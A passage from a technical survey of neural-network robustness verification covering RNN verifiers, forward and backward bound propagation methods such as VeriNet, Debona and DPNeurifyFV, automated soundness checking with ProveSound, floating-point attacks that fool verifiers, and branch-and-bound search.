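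*Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) revises how Prover fits its planes. Its verifier, DeepPrism, fits the lower and upper planes in one LP, minimising a combination of the volume between them and a measure of how steeply they tilt. Two separate LPs would give equally good planes, because the objective and the constraints both split into one part for each plane. The paper nevertheless presents the joint fit as its advantage over Prover, which fits each plane separately. The volume term is also equivalent to what Prover approximates by sampling, so the main addition is the tilt penalty. It can make a difference because many planes can tie on volume, as in the example with σ(x)·y.

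With single planes and changes of up to 0.012, the three verifiers certified these percentages of MNIST images.

| Frames | Hidden units | LSTM layers | RNN-Guard | Prover | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 40 | 45 | 83 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 62 | 86 | 93 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 7 | 14 | 53 |

The gain is much smaller on speech. On the classifier for 35 spoken words, DeepPrism certified 46% at −100 dB and Prover certified 44%. On film reviews, DeepPrism certified 84% and Prover 77% at a radius of 0.05. At a radius of 0.09, DeepPrism certified 28% and Prover 27%.

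DeepPrism's advantage over Prover also nearly disappears when both verifiers combine several planes with learned weights. How the rectangle is divided then matters more. On a two-layer MNIST network at radius 0.020, DeepPrism certified 20% of images with Prover's four triangles and 54% with four rectangles, in about the same time. With sixteen rectangles, it certified 64% but took 77% longer.

*Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) adds case splits to POPQORN's bounds. When the bounds fail to prove robustness, the verifier picks a hidden neuron whose pre-activation may be positive or negative, analyses the two cases separately and recomputes the bounds for all later time steps. It prioritises neurons that strongly influence the output, and splits those at early time steps first because their errors propagate through more later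 steps.

Lin and Hong raised the radius in steps of 0.001 until POPQORN's bounds failed on a sequence, then tested whether splitting could prove robustness at that radius. On handwriting strokes, splitting proved robustness for 119 of 400 failures with 30 time steps, 78 with 35, 66 with 40 and 57 with 45. A fixed number of splits removes a smaller share of the error as the sequence grows. Each success may extend the certified radius by only 0.001.

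The LSTMs in the same study had at most seven steps and 32 hidden units. Splitting recovered 112 of 176 failures at two steps but only 42 of 200 at seven. Zero has no special role for the sigmoid and tanh functions in LSTMs, so the verifier splits at the point that leaves the least area between the bounding lines. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) had already used nonzero split points in LSTMs. It also handles splits on a cell-state value, which affect two relaxations because the value feeds both a product and a tanh.

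Other recent work uses different methods. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) bounds how fast the output can change with the input. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses hybrid zonotopes for recurrent networks in feedback loops.

### How long a sequence can be

Among the experiments that state a sequence length, the longest sequences for vanilla networks have 45 steps, in Lin and Hong's work. The longest for LSTMs are the digit recordings used to test Prover, which average about 15 frames. These lengths are enough for short gestures and single spoken words, but not for a paragraph of text or a controller that runs for hours.

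Unrolling also proves nothing about sequences longer than the one unrolled. A proof for 45 steps does not cover step 46, because the verifier has not bounded the hidden state at that step. A proof for all lengths needs an invariant, a property of the hidden state that holds at the start and that every step preserves.

For example, let h_t = ReLU(0.5·h_{t−1} + x_t), with h_0 = 0 and every x_t in [−1, 1]. Unrolling ten steps shows that h_10 is at most about 1.998, but doesn't bound later steps. The invariant 0 ≤ h ≤ 2 bounds the state at every step. If it holds before a step, the new state is at most 0.5·2 + 1 = 2, and a ReLU output is never negative, so it also holds after the step. Checking this requires only one copy of the network.

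In *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) find invariants automatically and use them to turn a recurrent problem into non-recurrent ones. They report that their prototype was orders of magnitude faster than the state of the art. According to Ryou and colleagues, however, the method handles only vanilla networks, not LSTMs.

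## Symbolic intervals after DeepPoly, 2020 to 2022

Carrying equations forward from the inputs, as Neurify does, takes time proportional to a network's depth, while back-substitution takes time that grows with the square of the depth. The difference matters most when a verifier splits a problem into cases, because each case needs new bounds. A forward pass can also record how much error each relaxed neuron adds to the output, which helps the verifier choose the next split. Between 2020 and 2022, three groups developed Neurify's approach further, and two of them brought back some form of backward substitution.

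### VeriNet: one equation and a list of errors

Henriksen and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* (2020), presented VeriNet, a complete verifier for ReLU networks from Imperial College London. Its method, error-based symbolic interval propagation (ESIP), stores one linear equation per neuron instead of two. The equation q(x) gives the neuron's value in terms of the inputs if every earlier unstable ReLU lies on its lower line. For each such ReLU h, ESIP also stores an error E_h, the largest change in the neuron's value if h were on its upper line instead. The neuron's value then lies between

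q(x) + Σ_h min(E_h, 0) and q(x) + Σ_h max(E_h, 0).

The concrete lower bound is the minimum of the first expression over the input box, and the concrete upper bound is the maximum of the second. At an unstable ReLU, VeriNet uses Neurify's parallel lines. It multiplies the equation and all existing errors by the slope u/(u − l), then adds a new error equal to the gap between the lines, −l·u/(u − l). At a weighted sum, it combines the equations and the errors using the same weights.

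In the shared two-input network, x3 and x4 both range over [−2, 2], so the slope is 0.5 and each ReLU adds an error of 1.

| Quantity | Equation | Error from x5 | Error from x6 | Concrete bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x5 | 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 | 1 | 0 | [−1, 2] |
| x6 | 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 | 0 | 1 | [−1, 2] |
| x7 = x5 + x6 | x1 | 1 | 1 | [−1, 3] |
| x8 = x5 − x6 | x2 | 1 | −1 | [−2, 2] |

These bounds match Neurify's, but ESIP keeps the sign of each error, so errors can cancel later. If a later neuron added x7 and x8, the errors from x6 would cancel, and ESIP would bound the sum between x1 + x2 and x1 + x2 + 2. Adding Neurify's two equations separately gives bounds of x1 + x2 − 1 and x1 + x2 + 3, which are twice as far apart.

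The outputs have four errors each, because both second-layer ReLUs are also relaxed.

| Quantity | Equation | x5 | x6 | x9 | x10 | Concrete bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x11 | 0.75·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | [−0.25, 5.5] |
| x12 | 0.5·x2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | [−1, 2] |
| x11 − x12 | 0.75·x1 + 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | [0.25, 4] |

VeriNet subtracts the errors one by one before adding them up, so the error from x10 cancels and the lower bound of 0.25 proves the property. Fast-Lin reached the same bound by working backward. The two bounds agree because each error acts as an extra variable with a fixed range, which makes the result a zonotope.

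According to Henriksen and Lomuscio, the latest Neurify program already used ESIP, although *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* describes two equations per neuron.

The errors reduce the speed advantage of forward propagation, because each layer has to update the errors of all earlier unstable ReLUs. ESIP's running time is therefore close to linear in depth only when few ReLUs are unstable. For the MNIST classifier with nine layers of 200 neurons, one pass takes about 251 million multiplications if no ReLU is unstable and 475 million if all of them are. The second figure equals the earlier count for back-substitution, but that count covers only the lower bounds, while ESIP's covers both lower and upper bounds.

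VeriNet also covers sigmoid and tanh. Henriksen and Lomuscio prove which upper line leaves the least area between itself and the curve. The best choice is the line joining the curve's endpoints if that line is sound. Otherwise it is the tangent at the interval's midpoint or, if that is also unsound, the tangent that passes through the curve's left endpoint. ESIP then stores only the largest gap between the upper and lower lines, so in effect it still uses parallel lines.

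### Using the errors to choose a split

When its bounds are too loose, VeriNet uses an LP solver to find a possible counterexample, then searches around it by gradient descent. If the search finds no violation, VeriNet splits a hidden neuron. It scores each neuron by how much its error loosens the relevant bounds. The score is the sum of the neuron's positive errors at every wrong class that is still possible, plus the size of any negative error at the correct class multiplied by the number of those wrong classes.

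If the bias of x12 in the small network were 0.5 higher, the smallest true difference between the outputs would be 0.5, but VeriNet's lower bound would be −0.25, so VeriNet would need to split a ReLU. The ReLU that produces x10 would have the highest score, 1, followed by the one that produces x5, with 0.5. Splitting the ReLU for x10 would not help, because x10 cancels from the difference that the proof depends on. The score doesn't account for this cancellation because it is computed for each output separately.

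Henriksen and Lomuscio, in *DEEPSPLIT* (2021), added to the score the indirect effect of a split, which also tightens the relaxations of later neurons. At x8, the error from x5 is 1 and the upper bound is 2, so splitting x5 is estimated to remove half the error that x10 introduces. Half of x10's score therefore goes to x5, and both neurons then score 1.

DeepSplit also gives the LP solver more information about each split. In the modified network, when x7 ≥ 0, VeriNet would require only that the upper equation x1 + 2 be at least 0, which is always true, so the difference x1 + 0.5 could still be −0.5. DeepSplit adds variables s5 and s6, each between 0 and 1, for the fraction of each error that is used. The split then requires x1 + s5 + s6 ≥ 0, so the difference, now x1 + s5 + s6 + 0.5, is at least 0.5. In the other case, x9 is 0 and the difference is again 0.5, so one split completes the proof.

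### VeriNet against Neurify and DeepPoly

The first comparison used 1,350 robustness queries on three fully connected MNIST networks with 48 to 1,024 ReLUs and a one-hour limit per query. VeriNet found all 453 counterexamples in under a second each, while Neurify timed out on several. Counting each timeout as an hour, VeriNet was 4,068 times faster on these cases. Almost all of that gain came from the gradient search, since VeriNet needed to split in only one case. Among the 810 robust cases, VeriNet was about ten times faster on most that required splitting. This second speedup is better evidence for the error-based choice of neuron, because Neurify's program split all the neurons in one layer before moving to the next.

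On the convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, VeriNet proved 42 of 50 images robust at radius 5 and Neurify proved 37. At radius 10, each proved one. VeriNet also ran on a CIFAR-10 network with 56,384 ReLUs, which Neurify could not analyse. There, VeriNet proved 37 of 50 images robust at radius 0.2 and none at 0.5. The CIFAR-10 radii are presumably fractions of a grey level.

Henriksen and Lomuscio compared VeriNet with DeepPoly only on sigmoid and tanh networks, each with 3,000 hidden neurons. VeriNet proved more images robust, which they attribute mainly to its choice of lines. The full version of VeriNet had an hour per image to split neurons. Their plots also include a version without splitting, but the paper lists no counts. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about forward and backward passes on ReLU networks.

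### Debona: separate slopes at the price of a backward pass

ESIP's single list of errors works only if a neuron's two lines are parallel. *Debona* (Brix and Noll, 2020) drops that restriction by keeping Neurify's upper line and setting the lower one separately. If the lower equation ranges over [a, b] with a < 0 < b, Debona keeps it when a + b ≥ 0 and replaces it with zero otherwise.

Brix and Noll derive this rule by minimising the sum of the gaps at the two ends of the interval, which for a straight line also minimises the area. The result is CROWN's rule, including the slope of 1 for ties, except that Debona applies it to the range of the lower equation alone. On the small network, it fails as CROWN does, giving a lower bound of −1 on x11 − x12.

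When a neuron's two lines have separate slopes, the gap between them varies with the input, so one number can no longer describe it. Debona therefore traces each neuron back to the input layer, in effect using back-substitution within Neurify's search. Brix and Noll acknowledge that the number of steps then grows with the square of the number of layers.

The comparison includes Debona 1.0, which reimplements Neurify with parallel lines, and Debona 1.1, which adds the separate slopes. The experiments used 1,000 MNIST images per network, with a time limit of one hour per image. The radius was 10 for the fully connected networks and 5 for the convolutional one. The width column gives the average width of the output interval before any splitting, and the times cover only images that all three programs settled.

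| Hidden layers | Width, 1.0 | Width, 1.1 | Proved, Neurify | Proved, 1.0 | Proved, 1.1 | Time, 1.0 (s) | Time, 1.1 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 24 | 21.6 | 19.1 | 222 | 227 | 227 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 × 50 | 40.5 | 34.0 | 215 | 250 | 264 | 31.1 | 13.1 |
| 2 × 512 | 227.6 | 171.5 | 12 | 17 | 59 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 × 50 | 22.4 | 17.9 | 218 | 268 | 301 | 75.0 | 29.6 |
| 5 × 24 | 24.5 | 21.9 | 246 | 260 | 270 | 75.6 | 42.8 |
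| Convolutional | 21.5 | 14.6 | 673 | 674 | 865 | 5.9 | 5.2 |

The benefit of tighter bounds outweighed the extra work of back-substitution. On the convolutional network, Debona 1.1 verified 191 more images than version 1.0 with very few splits, so the gain came almost entirely from the bounds. However, none of these networks is deep enough for the quadratic growth in that work to be a serious problem.

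Despite the tighter bounds, the number of counterexamples found on the 2 × 512 network fell from 252 to 224, which Brix and Noll attribute to a change in search order. On the same network, 717 of the 1,000 images remained undecided.

Debona 1.0 differs from Neurify only in its implementation. It uses processor cores more fully, stops LP calls after 30 seconds and fixes bugs that had led Neurify to report two images as robust when they had counterexamples.

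### Fresh variables: a forward pass with one step back

*Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz, 2022) introduces DPNeurifyFV, a verifier that uses separate slopes without a full backward pass. It carries a lower and an upper equation forward but gives some relaxed neurons their own variable, called a fresh variable. It stores such a neuron's two equations and uses the variable in their place in later layers, where its coefficients can cancel. To compute a concrete bound, the verifier replaces the fresh variables with the stored equations, using DeepPoly's sign rule. One replacement is enough because the stored equations contain only inputs.

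The idea comes from *NeuroDiff* (2020), a verifier that bounds the difference between two similar networks. Choosing the right neurons is the difficult part, as the upper bound on x11 in the small network shows. These results use a lower slope of 0 at x5 and x6, as Kern and colleagues do in their example on a nearly identical network.

| Fresh variables | Upper bound on x11 |
|---|---|
| none | 6 |
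| x5 | 6 |
| x6 | 5.33 |
| x5 and x6 | 5.5 |
| DeepPoly, full back-substitution | 5.5 |
| True maximum | 5 |

With a variable for x6 alone, the forward pass gives a tighter bound than DeepPoly because it also uses Neurify's separate ranges for the lower and upper equations, which back-substitution cannot use. Adding a variable for x5 loosens the bound because the second layer's equations then contain no inputs, so x1 and x2 can no longer cancel there.

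NeuroDiff adds variables as early in the network as possible. Kern and colleagues found that on an ACAS Xu network this tightened the output bound at first, but loosened it greatly as the number of variables grew. DPNeurifyFV therefore limits the share of neurons in each layer that get a variable, and prioritizes unstable neurons with wide ranges.

When the bounds fail to prove the property, DPNeurifyFV halves the range of one input, as ReluVal does. To choose the input, it adds up the absolute values of each input's coefficients in the equations of all unstable neurons, multiplies the sum by the width of that input's range, and picks the input with the largest result. If a smaller box gives looser bounds, it keeps the bounds from the larger box.

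The tests covered four ACAS Xu properties on 45 networks, or 180 cases, with one processor thread and a 60-second limit per case. The other verifiers were nnenum, which had scored highest on ACAS Xu in a 2021 competition, and ZoPE, which uses zonotopes and splits inputs. The total times include only settled cases.

| Verifier | Proved | Counterexamples | Undecided | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
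| nnenum | 131 | 44 | 5 | 1,048 |
| ZoPE | 132 | 44 | 4 | 206 |
| DPNeurifyFV, no fresh variables | 124 | 45 | 11 | 1,391 |
| DPNeurifyFV, NeuroDiff's choice of variables | 133 | 45 | 2 | 76 |
| DPNeurifyFV, without its rule for splitting inputs | 132 | 45 | 3 | 346 |
| DPNeurifyFV | 133 | 45 | 2 | 53 |

Adding at most 20 fresh variables made the verifier 26 times faster, while the improved way of choosing them cut the remaining time by only about a third. The version without fresh variables is the most similar to Neurify of those tested, since it carries two equations forward, but it uses DeepPoly's slopes. Kern and colleagues did not test Neurify itself or full back-substitution, so their results do not show whether a complete backward pass would have been faster still.

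### Forward and backward passes in the same verifier

DeepSplit gives a more direct measurement because it runs both passes. It first back-substitutes with DeepPoly's slopes, then runs ESIP and keeps the tighter bound at each neuron. It still needs ESIP because it uses ESIP's errors to choose the next split. Henriksen and Lomuscio tested DeepSplit with one component removed at a time on an MNIST network with two layers of 256 neurons.

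| Version | Cases solved | Time (s) | Branches explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete program | 75 | 32 | 8,643 |
| Without back-substitution | 72 | 5,568 | 1,470,569 |
| Without the indirect effect | 75 | 430 | 174,040 |
| With VeriNet's split constraints | 75 | 185 | 82,966 |

Removing back-substitution slowed the program the most, by a factor of 176. Each branch took just under four milliseconds with or without it. However, the network had only two hidden layers, which is the most favourable setting for back-substitution because there are so few layers to substitute through.

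On convolutional MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, DeepSplit proved 240 cases and VeriNet 188, but better splits and constraints also contributed to this gap. ETH Zurich's ERAN, running as a complete verifier, proved 251 cases but was among the slowest programs and found three counterexamples, compared with DeepSplit's 42.

For image classifiers of this depth, the evidence favours back-substitution, because its tighter bounds avoid enough splits to save far more time than the backward pass takes. DeepSplit still uses ESIP alone for its first attempt and adds back-substitution only after a split, which avoids the extra work on easy images.

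Forward propagation did best on networks with few inputs, where the equations are short and splitting inputs works well. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) later reported similar results for another verifier. Forward zonotopes with input splitting settled all 60 properties of a benchmark with four inputs and up to 500 unstable ReLUs, but settled only a few without splitting.

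## Testing and machine-checking whether verifiers are sound, 2020 to 2026

Comparing verifiers by the number of properties they prove assumes that the proofs are correct, and some are not. Brix and Noll rebuilt Neurify and discovered that the original had reported two images as robust even though both had counterexamples. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, cite occasional wrong results from Reluplex and from MIPVerify, a complete verifier that encodes the network as an MILP.

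A proof about a network in use depends on three separate claims:

- The verifier's rules are sound when applied to real numbers.
- The program carries out those rules correctly, without bugs or harmful rounding.
- The deployed network computes the same function as the network that the verifier analysed.

The hand proof for DeepPoly shows only that its rules are sound. DeepPoly also rounds its coefficients outward to protect its own calculations from rounding errors, but this accounts for only some of the rounding in the network.

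### Checking the rules automatically

Proving an analysis sound by hand takes expertise, and developers often change the analysis afterward, for example by stopping back-substitution early. ProveSound, which Singh and colleagues presented in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, automates the proof. Its input is a definition of the analysis in the ConstraintFlow language. The definition gives the constraints that every neuron's bounds must satisfy and one rule for each type of operation.

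The main difficulty is that a rule has to be sound on every network. Encoding all possible connections among 10,000 neurons would take about 100 million edges, far too many for a solver. But a rule uses only a few neurons at a time, so ProveSound builds a small symbolic graph containing the neuron being computed and its direct inputs, with unknowns for their values, weights and bounds. It places no constraints on how these neurons connect to the rest of the network, so the graph represents every place where the rule could apply.

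Some rules use the individual terms of a stored expression. If a rule replaces each neuron in an upper expression with that neuron's own bound, for example, ProveSound expands the expression into unknown coefficients and new neurons, and assumes that the new neurons also satisfy their constraints. It then uses Z3, a solver for logical formulas that contain arithmetic, to check whether the rule could ever produce a wrong bound.

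### DeepPoly's ReLU rule in the solver

Let p be the input of an unstable ReLU and c its output. The stored bounds on p are l, u, L and U. The ConstraintFlow definition of DeepPoly always uses a lower slope of 0, so the check has these parts:

- Assumptions: l < 0 < u, l ≤ p ≤ u, L ≤ p ≤ U and c = max(0, p).
- New bounds from the rule: l′ = 0, u′ = u, L′ = 0 and U′ = u·(p − l)/(u − l).
- Conclusion to prove: l′ ≤ c ≤ u′ and L′ ≤ c ≤ U′.

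Z3 searches for numbers that satisfy the assumptions and violate the conclusion. If none exist, the rule is sound in this case. If a programmer forgot the −l and wrote U′ = u·p/(u − l), Z3 could return l = −1, u = 1 and p = 1, where the ReLU outputs 1 but the upper bound is 0.5.

The two stable cases work the same way. But the printed definition tests for l > 0 and u < 0, so an input fixed at 0 falls into the unstable case, where the formula for the upper line divides by zero. The paper's explanation uses l ≥ 0 and u ≤ 0, which avoids the problem.

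Back-substitution is harder to check because the number of steps depends on the network's depth, so the definition has to include an invariant. For a lower bound, the invariant is that the current expression never exceeds the neuron's value. ProveSound checks that the invariant holds at the start and that a single replacement preserves it. By the same induction as in the hand proof, it then holds for any number of layers.

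The checks limit the width of a layer. For weighted sums, the main tests allowed up to 2,048 neurons per layer and expressions of up to 2,048 terms, and a scaling test went up to 8,192. Singh and colleagues prove that a successful check covers every network within the chosen limits. A sound rule can still fail the check if its author supplies an invariant that is too weak.

### What ProveSound proved

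ProveSound proved that rules for plain intervals, DeepZ, DeepPoly, CROWN, RefineZono, Hybrid Zonotope and Vegas, a verifier that combines DeepPoly's forward analysis with a backward one, are sound. To test whether it could also detect errors, Singh and colleagues planted random bugs in the definitions. The table gives times in seconds on a laptop processor, with up to 2,048 inputs for weighted sums and ten for max pooling.

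| Analysis | ReLU, proof | ReLU, bug found | Weighted sum, proof | Weighted sum, bug found | Max pooling, proof | Max pooling, bug found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 0.5 | 0.4 | 541 | 184 | 4 | 0.3 |
| DeepPoly and CROWN | 1.5 | 0.1 | 890 | 10 | 197 | 1,396 |
| DeepZ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 855 | 833 | 365 | 1,781 |
| RefineZono | 1.0 | 0.1 | 330 | 153 | 376 | 1,452 |

A developer needs to run these checks only once per rule, so even the 15 minutes for DeepPoly's weighted sum is acceptable. The existing analyses all passed, so the evidence that the checks catch errors comes from planted bugs rather than from mistakes in published methods.

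The check is most useful for new or modified rules. One new analysis, SymPoly, gives an unstable ReLU the lower bound (1 + ε)/2·x, where ε ranges from −1 to 1. A single proof therefore covers every slope from 0 to 1, including any an optimiser might choose. Another, PolyZ, keeps both DeepPoly's and DeepZ's constraints on each neuron.

ProveSound also checked two variants of DeepPoly: ReuseCert, which Neuton later ran, and BALANCE Cert, which stops back-substitution after two layers. Their reported times are unreliable because the paper gives the same figures for weighted sums, max pooling and ReLU in one table as it does for three other activation functions in another.

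A soundness check does not reject a rule for being needlessly loose. The printed DeepPoly rule for HardSwish, for example, is sound but loose. HardSwish is an activation function that returns 0 below −3, x above 3 and x·(x + 3)/6 in between. For some intervals [l, u] that cross zero, the rule's upper bound multiplies the function's value at u by x − l but does not divide by u − l. With l = −4 and u = 2, the bound reaches 10 at x = 2, where the function's value is about 1.67.

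ProveSound's experiments leave out sigmoid and tanh because their exponentials may make the solver's problem undecidable. The automated check therefore does not cover the transformers for these functions, where DeepPoly's printed proof has a gap. The check also uses only real arithmetic, so it does not test DeepPoly's interval coefficients or any other treatment of rounding.

### Testing the program

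A verifier can be unsound even when its rules are proved sound, because the program may implement them incorrectly. ProveSound checks a separate definition of the mathematics, not the code of ERAN or auto_LiRPA, which are large libraries written in general-purpose languages. Neuton reduces this risk by generating code from such a definition, and Singh and colleagues prove that the translation preserves the definition's meaning.

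For existing programs the alternative is testing, which is difficult because the correct answer is often unknown. If a verifier claims a proof that no other verifier can reproduce, and attacks find no counterexample, the claim may be correct or there may be a counterexample that nobody has found. The benchmark SoundnessBench avoids this problem by hiding known counterexamples in its networks, so a verifier that claims to have proved a property with a known counterexample is wrong. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because a verifier that always answered "unknown" would also pass.

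Rounding errors can also make a verifier with no ordinary bugs give a wrong answer. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) construct networks that exploit numerical errors in a complete verifier's MILP solver, so that the robustness the verifier computes differs from the network's actual robustness.

Such errors can arise when a computation mixes very large and very small numbers. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, so subtracting 2⁵³ again gives 0 instead of 1. If the network's decision depends on that 1, a solver that loses it analyses the wrong function. Outward rounding would return an interval that contains 1. DeepPoly rounds outward, so this attack does not work on it, but RefineZono and RefinePoly depend on the same kind of solver as the verifier that failed.

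### Finding counterexamples in the rounding error

Jia and Rinard show that an attacker can fool a verifier without modifying the network. They attacked MIPVerify on ordinary trained networks by searching for images that it certified as robust even though the network, when run in the deep-learning library PyTorch, misclassified a point in the allowed region.

The attack uses the fact that rounding makes a network's output fluctuate. When they changed one pixel by less than a millionth, the outputs jumped irregularly even though no ReLU changed state. These jumps are tiny, so they affect the classification only if the correct class is barely ahead. The attack finds such a case in three steps:

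1. It dims a natural image until MIPVerify is on the point of changing its answer. The dimmed image counts as robust, but one whose brightness factor is lower by at most 10⁻⁷ does not.
2. It uses MIPVerify to find the point in the region around the dimmed image where the correct class has almost its smallest lead.
3. It makes random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to patches of that point, stays inside the region, and keeps each change that reduces the lead as PyTorch computes it. It succeeds if the lead becomes negative.

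If the network is robust around some image of the class and assigns some other input to a different class, there is always an image with an arbitrarily small positive lead. The smallest lead in the region changes continuously as the image changes, so it takes every small positive value as it goes from positive to negative.

The experiment used two small convolutional networks trained for robustness, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. For 32 images from each dataset, the attack tried five routines that PyTorch can use for convolutions. The table shows how many of the 32 attacks succeeded.

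| Convolution routine | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

In total, 82 of 320 attacks succeeded. The Winograd routine, which rearranges the calculation to use fewer multiplications but makes larger rounding errors, was the easiest to exploit. The attack always worked when the starting point's lead was below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷. Most failures happened because MIPVerify timed out before the search had reached such a small lead, or because its arithmetic differed too much from PyTorch's.

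The attack selects images at the limit of robustness, so its 82 successes do not mean that a quarter of MIPVerify's proofs are wrong. The experiment also does not separate rounding in the solver from rounding in PyTorch, so in some cases MIPVerify may have been right about the network in exact arithmetic.

### Loose bounds as an accidental safety margin

CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the dimmed ones. Its relaxations underestimate the correct class's lead by much more than the rounding error, so it usually cannot prove robustness when the lead is small enough for rounding to matter.

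This protection disappears when CROWN's bounds are exact. Jia and Rinard built a network in which every early ReLU is always active, so the pre-activation of a later neuron u is a linear function of the input. They set the bias of u so that its pre-activation never exceeds 0. The network's two outputs are u and the constant 10⁻⁷. In exact arithmetic, u is always 0 and the constant is always the larger output, so CROWN reports the network as robust.

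When PyTorch runs the network, rounding can push u above 10⁻⁷ and change the predicted class. The search found inputs that cause this for all five convolution routines. Requiring a larger margin between the outputs would not prevent the attack, because a final layer can multiply both by 10⁷, which turns the constant 10⁻⁷ into an ordinary-looking score of 1.

Jia and Rinard did not attack DeepPoly. They say that DeepZ and DeepPoly account for rounding when a network computes each weighted sum directly, but not when it uses a more elaborate routine such as Winograd's. DeepPoly's published rules would probably offer little protection for this network. If the verifier uses 64-bit numbers, outward rounding widens the bound on u by much less than 10⁻⁷, while the network's 32-bit arithmetic produces far larger errors.

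### When the deployed network computes something else

A malicious network can also make its behaviour depend on the machine that runs it. Let d be the lead of one class over another, scaled to lie between −0.9 and 0.9. The attacker adds a neuron s that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, and changes the lead to

d − 2·ReLU(d − s) + 2·ReLU(−d − s).

In exact arithmetic, s is 1, so both ReLUs are inactive and the lead is still d. A machine that adds the terms from left to right in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴ and gets s = 0, so the lead becomes −d and every decision is reversed. A machine that combines the two large numbers first gets s = 1 and behaves as verified.

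A verifier that analyses the exact network correctly proves the original behaviour, but the first machine computes a different function from the one in the proof. Rounding the verifier's bounds more carefully does not fix this mismatch, and tests on the second machine would not reveal it.

GPUPoly allows for rounding in 32-bit sums added in any order, which should make the interval for s include 0 and so block the proof. But this allowance covers only 32-bit arithmetic. If the attacker uses 2¹¹ instead of 2²⁴, every order of addition gives s = 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, and GPUPoly's margin is too small to block the proof. A device that adds from left to right in 16-bit arithmetic still gets s = 0 and reverses the decisions.

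### Closing the gap between proof and deployment

Jia and Rinard argue that verifying a slightly larger region than necessary, for example a radius of 0.1 when the claim is for 0.09999, provides no guarantee. An attacker can scale a network's scores until rounding errors exceed any margin fixed in advance.

An MILP solver with exact rational arithmetic would remove the solver's errors. But every step that prepares the problem would also need to be exact, and the result would apply only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic, which deep-learning libraries do not provide. A solver with outward rounding is more practical. Its margins still have to match the routine and precision of the deployed network, so Jia and Rinard recommend stating which implementations a sound verifier's results cover.

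The deployed network can instead use coarser numbers. If all activations and weights are multiples of 1/16, and the biases are multiples of 1/256, every exact weighted sum is a multiple of 1/256. As long as an implementation's error stays below 1/512, rounding its result to the nearest multiple of 1/256 recovers the exact sum. Every machine then computes the same function, regardless of the order of additions. The drawbacks are that the weights and activations are less precise and that, as of 2021, researchers had studied robust training and verification much less for such networks than for ordinary ones.

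## Back-substitution inside complete verifiers, 2021 to 2026

A single pass of back-substitution is fast, but it often returns "unknown". A complete verifier can then split the problem into cases and bound each one, as Neurify did by splitting hidden neurons. Since about 2021, the leading complete verifiers have used back-substitution to bound these cases. A single pass no longer has to prove the whole property, but back-substitution may have to run on thousands or even billions of cases.

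Branch and bound keeps a list of open cases, starting with the original problem. The verifier bounds each case, discards it if the bound proves the property, and otherwise replaces it with two smaller cases. The proof is complete when the list is empty.

### One round on the small network

Suppose the property is that x7 stays below 2.5 when x1 and x2 range over [−1, 1]. The true maximum of x7 is 2, but DeepPoly's upper bound is 3. A search could go as follows:

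1. Bound the original problem. The upper expression for x7 is x1 + 2, which reaches 3, so the proof fails.
2. Test a point where the bound fails, such as x1 = 1 and x2 = −1. The network gives x7 = 2 there, so this is a false alarm.
3. Pick an unstable ReLU. At the test point, x3 = 0, and the upper line for x5 allows 1 although the true value is 0. The line for x6 is exact there. The whole error comes from x5, so the verifier splits on the sign of x3.
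4. Bound both cases. Where x3 ≤ 0, x5 is 0 and x7 is at most 0.5·x4 + 1, which never exceeds 2. The verifier discards this case. Where x3 ≥ 0, x5 equals x3, and the upper expression 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 still reaches 3.
5. Split the remaining case on the sign of x4. Now x7 is either 2·x1 or x1 + x2. Both are at most 2, so the list is empty and the property holds.

The proof takes five bounding runs: one for the original problem and two for each split.

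Li and colleagues choose the neuron to split this way, weighting each neuron's error at the test point by its effect on the bound. They give an example where splitting the neuron with the widest interval would be a poor choice. One neuron's input ranges over [−2, 18] and another's over [−4, 4], with equal weights. At the test point their inputs are 8 and 0, so their upper lines are too high by 1 and 2 respectively. Splitting the neuron with the narrower interval therefore removes twice as much error.

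Another approach is to try several splits before choosing one. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulates two levels of splits for a shortlist of neurons. It does this near the start of the search, where a poor choice affects the most cases. One of its scores counts the ReLUs that become stable in each half, a and b, and computes a·b/(a + b + 1). A split that stabilizes five ReLUs in each half scores 2.3, while one that stabilizes nine in one half and one in the other scores 0.8. The approach let verifiers solve up to 57% more problems.

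### Using the sign of a split neuron

Splitting on a neuron fixes its sign, which makes its ReLU linear and rules out some network inputs. Plain back-substitution uses the linear ReLU but ignores the restriction on inputs, so a split can make a bound worse.

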